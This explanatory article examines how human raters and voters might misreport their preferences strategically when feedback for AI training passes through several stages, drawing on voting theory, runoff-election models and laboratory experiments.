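# Strategic misreporting when human preferences for AI training are aggregated in stages

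## How people's preferences reach an AI model in stages

Developers of large language models, which power chatbots, use people's preferences to settle questions that nobody can write down as an exact rule, such as which of two answers is more helpful, how blunt a reply should be, and when the model should refuse. These preferences rarely reach the model directly. People rate answers or vote on principles, someone filters or summarises the results, and a later step turns what remains into training data or a written set of rules. A *stage* is any step that turns people's reports, or an earlier step's output, into something the next step uses. Someone who understands an early stage may see that a false report there would produce a final result they prefer. Voting theorists have studied the temptation to misreport in elections for more than fifty years, but research on it in AI training is much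 newer.

### From ratings and votes to a trained model

The best-known staged process is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a model that only continued text, into an assistant named InstructGPT. The company hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts (the requests users type), and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The model then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked the answers to each prompt. A person who does this work is a *rater*, also called a labeler or annotator.

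The team fitted a *reward model* to the rankings. This is a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. It is usually fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a one-point lead raises A's chance to about 73%. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most likely. Because the function can score any text, including answers no rater saw, one reversed comparison also shifts the scores of similar answers.

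In the last step, the model answered about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The trained model is called the *policy* when it is viewed as a rule for choosing an answer to each prompt.

The process can then repeat. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting new comparisons on the current best policy, fitting a new reward model and training a new policy, though most of their own comparisons came from the earlier, imitation-trained models. When the process repeats, a rater's report in one round affects which answers raters see in the next. If several raters judge the same answers, someone has to combine their judgments, for instance by majority rule, before fitting the reward model. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

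RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it beside instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right. Human comparisons matter most when a program can't check the answer.

A public input process starts from principles instead of answers. Members of the public, here called *participants*, propose statements about how a model should behave and vote on one another's proposals. The organisers filter the statements and draft a "constitution" from those with broad support, and the developers train a model to follow it. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) did this with about 1,000 American adults in *Collective Constitutional AI*. In a looser version, *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed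 more than 1,000 people worldwide and then changed parts of its published rules for model behaviour.

In both processes, the question people answer is very different from what their answers help decide. For example, a rater picks between two replies to one prompt, but the result is a policy that will answer millions of other prompts.

### Sincere reports, strategic misreports and their look-alikes

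A *sincere report* matches the person's own preference among the options shown. A *strategic misreport* departs from that preference to get a final result the person likes better. Conitzer and Walsh give an example in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. Three voters each name one of the options a, b and c. The option with the most votes wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. Voter 3 likes c best, then b, then a, and expects one of the others to vote for a and the other for b. If voter 3 sincerely votes for c, the result is a three-way tie, which a wins, and that is voter 3's worst outcome. Voter 3 can make b win instead by falsely voting for b.

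The size of the temptation has a simple formula. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of voting and auction rules that computers learn from data, present it for auctions, and it carries over to ratings and votes:

gain = max over r′ of [ u(r′, others) − u(r, others) ]

Here r is the person's sincere report, r′ is any report they could make instead, "others" is everyone else's reports, and u is the value the person places on the result. If voter 3 values c at 3, b at 2 and a at 0, the gain is 2. A rule is *strategyproof* if this gain is zero for every person, whatever their preferences and the others' reports. In a staged process, u has to be the value the person places on the final model, because a report that looks pointless or self-defeating at its own stage can still benefit the person in the end.

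Conitzer and Walsh call strategic misreports "manipulation" without implying blame, and they note that the result is sometimes harmless. They also list drawbacks. A well-liked option can lose because everybody expects it to, and then nobody learns how popular it was. People who know less about how the vote stands cast less effective votes, and everyone spends effort on tactics. For AI training, the loss of information is probably the most serious drawback, because developers keep the reports and reuse them as data about what people want.

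Many reports are wrong, or look wrong, even though the rater isn't trying to influence the final result. The mildest case is noise. A rater who slightly prefers short answers might pick the short one only three times in four. Over many comparisons these errors tend to average out, and the Bradley–Terry model already allows for them.

Other reports reflect no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, for raters who had scored the identical exchange more than once. One rater scored the same greeting, "Hello" followed by a stock offer of help, three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Inconsistent scores can also come from carelessness. A rater gave 47 points to an answer that only repeated the prompt, and 1 point to the same answer at another time. The score of 1 shows that the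 rater could recognise the failure, so the 47 suggests that they had not read the answer properly.

Sabotage is deliberate, but it is not strategic if the saboteur has no stake in the result. For example, a contractor who is angry about pay might spend an afternoon marking the worse answer as the better one without caring how the model turns out. Someone who did the same because they wanted the model to fail would be misreporting strategically. Having strong views is also different from being strategic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists *strategic* and *ideologically motivated* as separate types of rater. This distinction is right because an ideologically motivated rater may report exactly what they prefer.

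Unlike a tired, indifferent or angry rater, a strategic rater bases their report on the rule and on what they expect other people to report, so they have reason to change it if the designer changes how the stages connect. The usual quality check is to give a rater the same item twice and compare the scores for consistency, but a strategic rater who follows a fixed plan will pass.

A one-sided error also does not prove that anyone planned it. In PluriHarms, a second dataset in which people scored the harmfulness of prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Random answering could produce part of that gap if most of the prompts were harmful, since it pulls a rater's average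 toward the middle of the scale. Of 44 repeated PRISM ratings that differed by at least 15 points, the same team attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference. Their scheme had no category for strategy, so the count cannot be used to estimate how common strategic misreporting is.

A model can also drift from what a community thinks when every rater reports sincerely. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) studied an organiser who decides which rater judges which item. Suppose past ratings suggest that Alice is more likely than Bob to call health answers unsafe, and that Bob is more likely than Alice to call political answers unsafe. Giving Alice the health answer and Bob the political one raises the expected number of "unsafe" verdicts without anyone lying or changing anyone's workload. The team simulated such assignments using recorded judgments from 104 people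 about chatbot safety. In one division of the data, the share of new answers that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose from about 16% to 72%; in another, it rose from 0% to 5%. The effect evidently depends a great deal on the material. Because the organiser does the steering, a rule that made every rater honest would not prevent it.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1975) each proved that with three or more possible outcomes, every deterministic voting rule other than a dictatorship gives some voter, at some set of preferences, a reason to misreport. A rule is deterministic if the same votes always produce the same winner, and it is a dictatorship if one fixed person's favourite always wins. The theorem also covers rules that nobody has invented yet, so a cleverer way of counting the votes would not remove the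 incentive to misreport.

It has conditions, and a designer can try to work outside them. With only two possible outcomes, majority voting is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help that option. RLHF doesn't meet this two-outcome condition, even though each comparison shows two answers, because the outcome is the policy and there are vastly more than two possible policies.

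The theorem also assumes that voters may hold any ranking of the options. If the options lie along a line, such as how strict a model should be, and everyone likes options less the further they lie on either side of their ideal point, then choosing the median of people's favourites is strategyproof. As Conitzer and Walsh observe, the designer cannot make preferences take this shape if they do not already have it. A rule that uses chance can also be strategyproof, but Gibbard proved in 1977 that it must then be a lottery over rules in which either at most one person's vote counts or at most two options can win. The simplest example is *random dictatorship*, which draws one person by lot and does what that person prefers.

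Raters in RLHF do not rank whole policies, so RLHF is not a voting rule in the theorem's exact sense and needed its own proofs. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reports that Kleine Buening and colleagues supplied one, showing that RLHF is not strategyproof when raters' choices are partly random.

All of this concerns whether a profitable misreport exists somewhere. How often one exists is a different matter, and here the general mathematics gives little help. Suppose one draws every voter's ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. By the main result of *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011), the chance that some voter can gain by misreporting is at least

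ε^15 / (10^39 · n^67 · k^166)

where n is the number of voters, k the number of options, and ε the rule's distance from the nearest rule that no one can manipulate. For 100 voters and three options this comes to less than one in 10^252. The figure is a floor, and the true frequency may be enormously higher. For three options, *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) contains a proof that even a random misreport by a random voter succeeds with "non-negligible" probability, a technical term that leaves room for very small numbers. Real people's preferences are not uniformly random either. Anyone who wants to know how often misreporting would pay in a particular process has to examine that process.

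The theorem also doesn't show how much a misreporter gains, because it uses only rankings. Getting a second choice instead of a third counts the same whether the voter barely notices the difference or cares about it intensely.

People may not misreport their preferences even when doing so would help them. Voter 3 in the example above needed a good idea of how the other two would vote. Theorists often assume that a manipulator knows all the other votes, which Conitzer and Walsh regard as a rough approximation at best. Finding a false report that helps can also be hard. For some rules the problem is intractable in the worst case, and rules that eliminate options over several stages tend to be harder to manipulate than one-stage rules. This difficulty is weak protection, however, because worst cases may be rare. For a rule that eliminates options one by one, one algorithm often found manipulations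 quickly, even with hundreds of options. People may also be able to manipulate a vote using a decent rule of thumb instead of an algorithm.

### What the rater's answer is for

The definitions above compare what a person reports with that person's own preference, but in RLHF, developers only sometimes ask raters for their own preferences. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles a rater can play, and misreporting means something different in each.

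In the first role, *extension*, raters apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to settle. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". They answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room and, when choosing raters, marked down candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A rater in this role who dislikes the developer's line on refusals should still follow it, since reporting their own taste, however sincerely, would be a mistake. Misreporting here means knowingly departing from what the developer would choose, and the developer can look for it by comparing the ratings with its own labels.

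A rater may instead supply *evidence* about a fact, such as whether a medical dosage is correct, or about a community's standards, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Coyne puts a 2022 Anthropic project in this category, in which researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. A misreport here is a statement the rater does not believe. For example, a rater asked whether most people would find a joke offensive may think the joke is fine but know that most people would object. Answering "fine" would then be a misreport, even though it is the rater's own view of the joke.

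The third role is *authority*. The raters' judgments bind the developer, which has agreed to defer to them because they are a representative group, something like a small legislature. Each report is now a vote, and strategic misreporting is strategic voting. Some political theorists see nothing wrong with it. The complaint that seems hardest to answer is that it gives unequal influence to those who understand how votes are counted. Common quality checks can do damage in this setting. Coyne argues that agreement with the developer's labels, or with other raters, is the wrong test for people whose role is to represent a population that disagrees. A designer who removes outliers to catch strategic voters will also remove sincere dissenters.

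For the first two roles, then, "preference" in the definition of a sincere report has to mean the answer the rater believes is correct for the task. Task instructions often leave unclear what counts as correct. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne doubts that a rater could tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own understanding of the words. Ratings collected under such instructions mix answers to different questions, and no later analysis can separate the false answers from the true ones.

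Once the designer has decided what the reports should express, four tasks remain. The first is to find the false reports that would benefit the people making them, by tracing a changed report through every stage to the final model. The second is to estimate how many people will make such reports, which depends on what they know, what they care about and how much effort they will make. The third is to choose the rules, which should depend on both answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a trade-off between strategyproofness, which removes the incentive to misreport, and the quality of the final policy. Preventing a misreport that hardly anyone would attempt may not justify the loss in quality. The fourth is to test the result by searching thoroughly for misreports that still work. An and Du describe machine-learned auctions that appeared strategyproof during training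 but failed once researchers searched harder for profitable misreports.

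## Finding the false reports that pay in a staged vote

The two-round runoff is a staged process simple enough to check by hand. In the first round, everyone votes for one option, and an option with more than half the votes wins. Otherwise, the top two options advance to a second round. Suppose 100 people use this rule to decide how a model should handle a contested request, such as a question about how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Option A is to answer directly, option B is to answer with a warning, and option C is to decline.

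To find false reports that would benefit the voters who make them, an analyst starts with the result of sincere voting and lists, for each group of like-minded voters, the results its members would like better. For each of those results, the analyst works out which options would have to reach the second round and whether the group could get them there by changing its own first-round votes. The second round needs no search, because a majority vote between the last two options is strategyproof.

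### Compromise votes

Suppose the 100 people have these preferences:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A (answer directly) | B (answer with a warning) | C (decline) |
| 29 | B | A | C |
| 31 | C | B | A |

If everyone votes sincerely, A gets 40 votes, C gets 31 and B gets 29, so B drops out. B's supporters then vote for A, which beats C by 69 to 31. But B would have beaten A by 60 to 40 and C by 69 to 31, which makes it the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote.

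A's supporters have no reason to lie, because their favourite wins. B's supporters want B to win but already give B all their votes. The 31 supporters of C got the result they like least. C would lose the second round to either opponent, so the best result they can get is B. If two of them vote for B, the first round becomes A 40, B 31, C 29, and B then beats A by 60 to 40. One such vote would only tie B and C at 30. Each of the two voters casts a *compromise vote*, a first-round vote for a less-liked but stronger option to keep a worse one from winning.

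C's supporters need only a rough poll to cast a compromise vote, because all they have to know is that C would lose the second round and that B is close behind C. They don't have to agree on how many of them will vote falsely, since any number from 2 to 31 makes B the winner. A's supporters can counter this only if few of C's supporters switch. If just two vote for B, three of A's supporters can put C back in the second round by voting for C. If all 31 switch, B has 60 votes and wins outright, whatever A's supporters do.

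These preferences fit on a line from answering to declining, with B in the middle. The median rule would therefore elect B and give nobody a reason to lie, but the runoff gives C's supporters one. A designer who knows that preferences fit on a line still needs a rule that uses that fact.

### Pushover votes

The next example keeps the three rankings but changes the group sizes: 45 people rank A, B, C; 30 rank B, A, C; and 25 rank C, B, A. Under sincere voting, A and B reach the second round, and B wins by 55 to 45. This time A's supporters could do better by misreporting. A loses to B but would beat C by 75 to 25, so they would like C to take B's place in the second round. Some of them can vote for C in the first round and return to A in the second. A first-round vote for a weak option, cast so that one's favourite faces it in the second round, is called a *pushover vote*. The result depends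 on how many of A's supporters cast one.

| A supporters who vote C | Who reaches the second round | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | A and B | B, 55–45 |
| 6 to 14 | A and C | A, 75–25 |
| 16 to 25 | B and C | B, 75–25 |
| 26 to 45 | No second round | C, with an outright majority |

With exactly 5 or 15 false votes, two options tie for second place.

These votes can backfire, unlike compromise votes. If all 45 of A's supporters decide to vote for C, C gets 70 votes and wins at once, which is the result they like least. A's supporters also need accurate information about the other voters. Suppose they are wrong about five people, and B actually has 35 supporters and C has 20. It then takes 16 false votes to lift C above B, but after ten, A no longer leads B, so no number of false votes works. C's supporters can also block the plan. If ten of A's supporters vote for C, three of C's supporters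 can vote for B, which puts B back in the second round with A.

Pushover votes can help the voters who cast them because gaining support sometimes makes an option lose a runoff. Suppose six of A's 45 supporters had instead sincerely ranked C first, A second and B third. The first round would be A 39, C 31, B 30, and A would beat C by 69 to 31. If those six then came to like A best, A would have 45 first-round votes, meet B instead of C, and lose. Voting theorists call this failure *nonmonotonicity*. A designer can look for it without knowing voters' motives, by moving the winning option up in a few rankings and checking whether it then loses.

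### Why safe stages do not make a safe process

A process made only of two-way majority votes isn't necessarily strategyproof, even though each vote would be on its own. An example with three voters shows this. Voter 1 ranks A, B, C; voter 2 ranks B, C, A; and voter 3 ranks C, A, B. They first vote between A and B, and then between the winner and C.

If all three vote sincerely, A beats B with the votes of voters 1 and 3. C then beats A with the votes of voters 2 and 3, so voter 1 gets their last choice. Suppose voter 1 instead votes for B in the first vote, despite preferring A. B wins and then beats C with the votes of voters 1 and 2. The false vote gets voter 1 their second choice instead of their third, even though lying is supposed to be pointless in a vote between two options.

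The first ballot is between A and B, but A would later lose to C, while B would beat C. Voter 1 is therefore effectively choosing between C and B, and prefers B. More generally, if F(s) is the final result that follows from a stage result s, a strategic voter values s at u(F(s)). If the stage is strategyproof, the voter can safely vote according to those values. But the ballot is meant to record which s the voter prefers in itself, and that preference can be the opposite of the strategic one whenever later stages might overturn the earlier result. The same structure would arise if raters chose between two drafts of a refusal rule and a wider group then compared the winning draft with the current rule.

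In this example the majority's preferences run in a circle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A voter can also gain from a false report when there is no circle. Suppose the order of votes is the same, but voter 1 ranks C, A, B, voter 2 ranks A, C, B, and voter 3 ranks B, A, C. A is now the Condorcet winner, and sincere voting elects it. Voter 1 can still get C, their favourite, by voting for B in the first vote, because B would win and then lose to C.

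Voter 3 can anticipate this. B can't win in the end, so voter 3 does better to vote for A, and A wins after all. Messner and Polborn (2011) note in *Miscounts, Duverger's Law and Duverger's Hypothesis* that sequences of two-way votes always let voters reason this way, working back from the last vote and ruling out bad choices one stage at a time. The first vote ends 2–1 for A, as it would if everyone were sincere, so nobody could tell from the totals that two of the three ballots are false.

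### When everyone votes strategically

Because one group's false votes can give another group a reason to respond, theorists look for an *equilibrium*, a set of votes in which nobody would gain by changing only their own vote. Niou (2001), in *Strategic Voting under Plurality and Runoff Rules*, concluded that strategic voting under the runoff rule ensures that the Condorcet winner wins if there is one. Niou also concluded that voters need to vote strategically less often under this rule than under plurality rule, where there is a single round and the option with the most votes wins. The compromise example is consistent with this, but the results of later models with other assumptions about what voters know are less encouraging.

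*A Theory of Strategic Voting in Runoff Elections* (Bouton, 2013) models a runoff in which even the less popular finalist can win the second round. A majority prefers both X and Y to Z but disagrees about which of the two is best, while a minority supports Z. Second-round voters are a fresh sample from the same population, so Z has some chance of winning any second round it reaches.

A single vote changes the result only in a near-tie, and strategic voters therefore ask which near-tie is most likely. When about n people vote, the chance that two options with expected vote shares p and q tie shrinks roughly in proportion to

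e^(−n(√p − √q)²)

With enough voters, one kind of near-tie becomes far more likely than the others, and people do best by voting as if it were the only one that could happen.

Bouton gives two numerical cases. In the first, X has 30% support, Y has 26% and Z has 44%. The most likely near-tie is between X and Y for second place. Its figure is (√0.30 − √0.26)², or about 0.0014, and smaller figures mean more likely events. Majority voters then back their own favourite to get it into the second round, and sincere voting is an equilibrium. In the second case, X has 38%, Y has 18% and Z still has 44%. The figure for a tie between X and Y rises to 0.0369. The figure for X falling one vote short of an outright majority and then losing to Z in an upset is 0.0364 (0.0292 for the shortfall plus 0.0072 for the upset). This event is more likely than the tie, so Y's supporters should vote for X, and sincere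 voting is no longer an equilibrium.

By the formula, the small difference between 0.0364 and 0.0369 makes one event about a hundred times as likely as the other among 10,000 voters, but only about 5% more likely among 100. Equilibrium results of this kind are therefore of little use for a panel of 100 people, where a person's best vote may depend on several near-ties at once.

Bouton also found equilibria in which only two options get votes. If everyone expects the whole majority to vote for X, a supporter of Y has almost no chance of getting Y into the second round, but voting for X helps to finish the election before Z can win by an upset. The same reasoning works with X and Y swapped, so the option that everyone abandons may be the Condorcet winner. When an outright win takes 50% of the vote, these equilibria exist as long as the minority makes up at least 6.7% of the voters.

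The equilibria in which only two options get votes depend on the risk of an upset in the second round. If exactly the same people vote in both rounds and nobody changes their mind, X can fall one vote short of a majority and still be certain to beat Z. Supporters of Y then lose nothing by voting for Y, and Bouton shows that the two-option equilibria disappear when the threshold for an outright win is 50% or higher. They come back if voters find a second round burdensome in itself.

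Messner and Polborn studied voters who know one another's preferences but face a small risk that any ballot goes uncounted. In their runoff model, first-round votes almost always spread over more than two options. Often only one result is possible, and if the majority's preferences don't form a cycle, that result is the Condorcet winner. A designer therefore needs to know who votes at each stage. A fixed panel that votes twice is close to their case. If the public votes first and a different group chooses between the finalists, the process is closer to Bouton's case, because first-round voters can't be sure what the second group will do.

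Some runoffs let an option win outright with less than half the vote, which avoids a second round. Bouton found that under such rules a divided majority can lose to the option it likes least. Suppose 40% is enough to win, and support is 41% for Z, 30% for X and 29% for Y. Z wins at once, although 59% of the voters like it least. No single supporter of Y has a reason to switch to X, because one vote is most likely to matter by pushing Z just below 40%, and a vote for Y does that as well as a vote for X. A vote for Y also helps Y in the second round that would follow. Defeating Z would take a large group switching together. Bouton calls this the *Ortega effect*, after Daniel Ortega, who won Nicaragua's presidency in 2006 with 38% of the vote against a divided majority.

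### Why pushover votes are fragile

Bouton's main model left out the voters most likely to cast pushover votes. In *Majority runoff elections*, Bouton and Gratton (2015) allowed for every ranking of three options and every strength of preference. They kept only equilibria that would survive a small error in a pre-election poll, because voters never know the expected result exactly. There are always equilibria in which two options share all the votes, and sometimes there is one in which all three get votes. None of these equilibria has everyone voting sincerely or includes any pushover votes.

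Pushover votes fail because they depend on a very precise balance of votes. If the most likely near-tie is over whether the front-runner gets an outright majority, the front-runner's supporters should vote for the front-runner. If it is between the other two options for second place, a vote for the front-runner is useless, and all these supporters should vote for one of the others. But the front-runner would then get no votes, which contradicts the assumption that they are the front-runner. Some supporters can stay while others leave only if the two near-ties are equally likely. Bouton and Gratton give an example with 47.549% for the front-runner, 28% for the weak opponent and 24.451% for the strong one. If the strong opponent's share slipped at all, many pushover voters would go back to the front-runner.

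There are two exceptions, and both matter for AI training. Bouton and Gratton accept that people in a small committee might know the expected votes precisely enough to make pushover voting work. A panel that sees running totals could be in the same position. The other exception arises when many voters are always sincere, because they keep the front-runner in the race while the strategic voters leave. If λ is the share of voters who are strategic, a pushover equilibrium requires

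(1 − λ) × (share of voters who like the front-runner best) > 1/3

If 45% of voters like the front-runner best, as in the pushover example, λ has to be below about 26%. So pushover votes are more likely to succeed when only a few voters are strategic. But such an equilibrium may not exist even when λ is that low.

Bouton and Gratton also found that strategic voting can eliminate a Condorcet winner. In their example, the Condorcet winner is the strong opponent, who is the first choice of 35% of voters and would beat the weak opponent by 51 to 49 and the front-runner by 65 to 35. Voters expect the front-runner to come close to an outright majority, with the weak opponent second. The strong opponent's supporters therefore divide according to which of those two they dislike more, and 20% of the electorate moves from the strong opponent to the front-runner. A few of the weak opponent's supporters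 move to the strong opponent, who they think has a better chance of beating the front-runner. The expected first-round result is 45% for the front-runner, 36% for the weak opponent and 19% for the strong opponent.

This contradicts Niou's conclusion, and the most plausible explanation is coordination. A majority would prefer the Condorcet winner to the eventual winner, but no one in that majority can change the result alone. Bouton and Gratton contrast their result with a 2007 model by Messner and Polborn, in which groups of voters can agree to change their votes together. In that model, if a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only result that can withstand such agreements. Whether strategic voting saves or eliminates a widely acceptable option may thus depend on whether people can talk to one another.

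### Dropping one option at a time

Voters find it easier to coordinate when the process drops only one option per round and holds a new ballot each time. Bag, Sabourian and Winter (2009), in *Multi-Stage Voting, Sequential Elimination and Condorcet Consistency*, proved that strategic voters then elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The simplest such rule drops the option with the fewest votes in each round until one is left. The result also holds for most familiar ways of scoring the ballots.

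An example from Bag and colleagues, with the options renamed, has three voters and four options. Voter 1 ranks L, K, M, N; voter 2 ranks M, K, L, N; and voter 3 ranks N, K, M, L. K would beat each of the others by 2 to 1, but it is nobody's first choice, so under sincere voting it gets no votes and drops out immediately. Strategic voters work backwards and see that K wins if it reaches the last round, while M wins if K drops out first, because M beats both L and N. The first round is therefore a choice between K and M. Voters 1 and 3 prefer K, so they vote for it, and it survives this round and the later ones for the same reason.

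The proof extends this reasoning to any number of options. It assumes that voters know one another's rankings and never cast a vote if another vote would never give them a worse result and would sometimes give them a better one. It also assumes that how people vote in a later round depends only on which options are left, not on who voted for what earlier. If there is no Condorcet winner, the rule elects an option that beats every other either directly or through a chain of majority wins. In the first three-voter example above, every option meets this condition, so the guarantee rules out none of them.

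The result requires eliminating options one at a time, with new ballots each round. Bag and colleagues show that it fails for a runoff that drops all but two options at once. If the Condorcet winner is dropped along with other options, what happens next depends on which others were dropped, so voters no longer face a simple choice between two final results. The result also fails if people submit all their choices at the start, or if an option can win early with a majority.

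The early win is the only difference between this rule and a two-round runoff with three options. If the compromise example always had a second round, even when one option had a majority, C would lose that round to either opponent. C's supporters could then gain nothing by voting for C, and their only useful choice would be to save B. With the early win, a vote for C could in principle help C win an outright majority. This is very unlikely with 31 supporters, but the possibility invalidates the proof. *Selecting the Condorcet Winner* contains a similar result for two other multi-stage rules, and shows that several common rules, including plurality and approval voting, do not always elect the Condorcet winner.

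None of these rules is strategyproof. They elect the Condorcet winner because people misreport their preferences. For example, K gets two first-round votes from people who prefer another option. The guarantee also assumes that voters have the considerable skill needed to work backwards. If only some of them do so, K may be eliminated in the first round.

### Whether misreporting does harm

Judged by majority preference, the compromise votes in the first example improved the result by replacing A with B, which 60 of the 100 people prefer. The pushover votes made the result worse by replacing B with A, which 55 of the 100 like less. In the Ortega effect, sincere voting itself makes the result worse.

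Unlike majority preference, *social welfare* reflects how much people care. It is the average of how good the result is for each person. Suppose everyone values their first choice at 10, their second at 5 and their third at 0. In the compromise example, social welfare rises from 5.45 under A to 6.45 under B. In the pushover example, it falls from 6.5 under B to 6 under A. In the first three-voter example, it stays at 5 when the result changes from C to B, because voter 3 loses as much as voters 1 and 2 gain together.

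The conclusion can reverse if people value the options differently. Suppose that in the compromise example the supporters of A and C value B at only 1, while B's supporters value A at 9. Social welfare is then 6.61 under A and 3.61 under B, so the compromise votes do serious harm. To decide whether to prevent compromise votes, a designer needs some measure of how strongly people feel, and first-round ballots don't provide one.

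Pushover votes distort the first-round totals even when they improve the result. Suppose ten of A's 45 supporters cast them. First-round support for declining then appears to be 35%, when it is really 25%. This error has no further effect if the developer uses only the winning option. But if the developer also uses the first-round totals, for example to decide how often the model should decline similar requests, the false votes affect the model in a way that even the people who cast them may not want, since they voted for C expecting it to lose.

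### The organiser's power over who meets whom

The organiser can exploit the stages too. In the three-voter example with circular preferences, the organiser determines the winner by choosing which two options are compared first.

| Option that waits | Winner if everyone is sincere | Winner if everyone is strategic |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | C |
| B | B | A |
| C | C | B |

When voters are sincere, the option left out of the first vote always wins. Strategic voting changes the winner in every row, but each option still wins in one row. An organiser who can predict how people will vote can therefore get any result by choosing the right order, and strategic voting changes only which order that is.

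De Santis, Di Crescenzo and Mustaro (2026), in *Strategic Partitioning and Manipulability in Two-Round Elections*, studied this power on a larger scale. Their organiser divides the options into two equal groups. Everyone votes for a favourite in each group, and the two group winners compete in a second round. The organiser knows the general pattern of preferences but not how anyone will vote. The options form a ring, and each voter has a randomly chosen favourite and likes each option less than the one before it, going clockwise from there.

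With 30 options, the organiser can put the target option and the eight after it in one group and the nine before it in the other, then deal the rest alternately between the two groups. Voters who start at any of the nine options before the target reach the target before any other option in its group. The target can therefore expect a third of the votes in its group, while no rival there can expect more than a fifteenth. The likely winner of the other group is the option nine places after the target, and about 70% of voters prefer the target to it. In simulations with 51 voters, the target won about 99% of the time. In about 92% of the simulated electorates, the organiser could make any of the 30 options win just by changing the groups.

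These figures are an upper limit. All the voters are sincere. De Santis and colleagues chose the ring because it gives the organiser the most control, and they don't claim that it reflects what people really want.

The organiser can have some power under ordinary preferences too. Take the compromise example and add an option D that all 100 people like least, such as ignoring the request. If the organiser pairs A with B and C with D, B beats A, C beats D, and B wins the final. If the organiser puts A, B and C in one group and D in the other, A wins its group with 40 votes and then beats D by 100 to 0. Adding D therefore lets the organiser defeat B, the Condorcet winner. C's supporters could still make B win with compromise votes, but B would have to overtake A instead of C, which takes 12 false votes rather than the two needed in the ordinary runoff.

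## What laboratory votes show about misreporting

A voter who could gain from a false vote may never notice the chance, or may not care enough to take it. This is hard to measure in real elections, because a ballot shows how someone voted but not what they wanted. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets participants' preferences by paying them according to which option wins. If a participant earns 19 euros when B wins and 17 euros when C wins, the participant has a reason to prefer B, and the experimenter can see that a vote for C when B is available is a misreport. The experimenter can also control what participants know about one another and repeat the election to see whether they learn.

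### Five candidates on a line

Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, had 734 students in Paris, Lille and Montreal elect one of five candidates. The students voted in 23 groups, 17 with 21 members and six with about 63. The candidates had fixed positions on a line from 0 to 20: A at 1, B at 6, C at 10, D at 14 and E at 19. Each voter drew a position on the same line, and groups of 21 had one voter at every position. Voters knew how positions were distributed but not which position each of the others held. They earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus the distance between their position and the winner's, so a voter at 11 earned 19 if C won and 10 if A won. C, in the middle, was the Condorcet winner.

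Each group held four elections under one rule and saw every candidate's score after each. The voters then drew new positions and held four more elections under another rule. All groups used plurality rule and the two-round runoff. Six groups also used approval voting, in which people approve as many candidates as they like and the one with the most approvals wins. Four groups used the single transferable vote, in which people rank the candidates. The last-placed candidate drops out, and that candidate's ballots pass to the next candidate ranked on them. This repeats until one candidate wins. Participants could not talk to one another, and the experimenters paid them based on one election drawn at random.

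The team then checked how well three kinds of model predicted the votes. A sincere voter picks the nearest candidate. A strategic voter picks the candidate v with the highest expected payment,

W(v) = Σ p(c, v) · u(c), summed over the candidates c

where u(c) is the voter's payment if c wins and p(c, v) is the chance that c wins if the voter votes for v. The team assumed that voters foresaw everyone else's votes correctly, apart from a tiny chance that one person would vote differently. The third kind of model is a rule of thumb. "Top two" means voting for the nearer of the two candidates with the most votes, and "top three" means voting for the nearest of the leading three.

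The table gives the share of votes that each model predicted correctly across all four elections, with the share for the fourth election in brackets. It leaves out votes for which a model did not make a unique prediction.

| Rule | Sincere | Strategic | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 54.2% (44.7%) | 66.7% (86.7%) | 66.5% (80.1%) | 68.5% (66.8%) |
| Runoff, first round | 62.1% (54.9%) | 57.3% (63.2%) | 56.9% (67.1%) | 70.6% (75.6%) |
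| Approval | No single prediction | 87.3% (87.4%) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Transferable vote | 90.9% (88.5%) | Not computed | Not tested | Not tested |

The sincere column measures misreporting, at least for the first two rules, but the strategic column does not, because a strategic vote in this sense is often sincere too. Under plurality, the share of votes that went to someone other than the voter's favourite rose from 31% in the first election to 55% in the fourth. In the first round of the runoff, it rose from 26% to 45%. Some of these votes must have been mistakes. In the second round, where the better vote is obvious, about 5% of votes still went to the worse-paying finalist, which gives an idea of how many.

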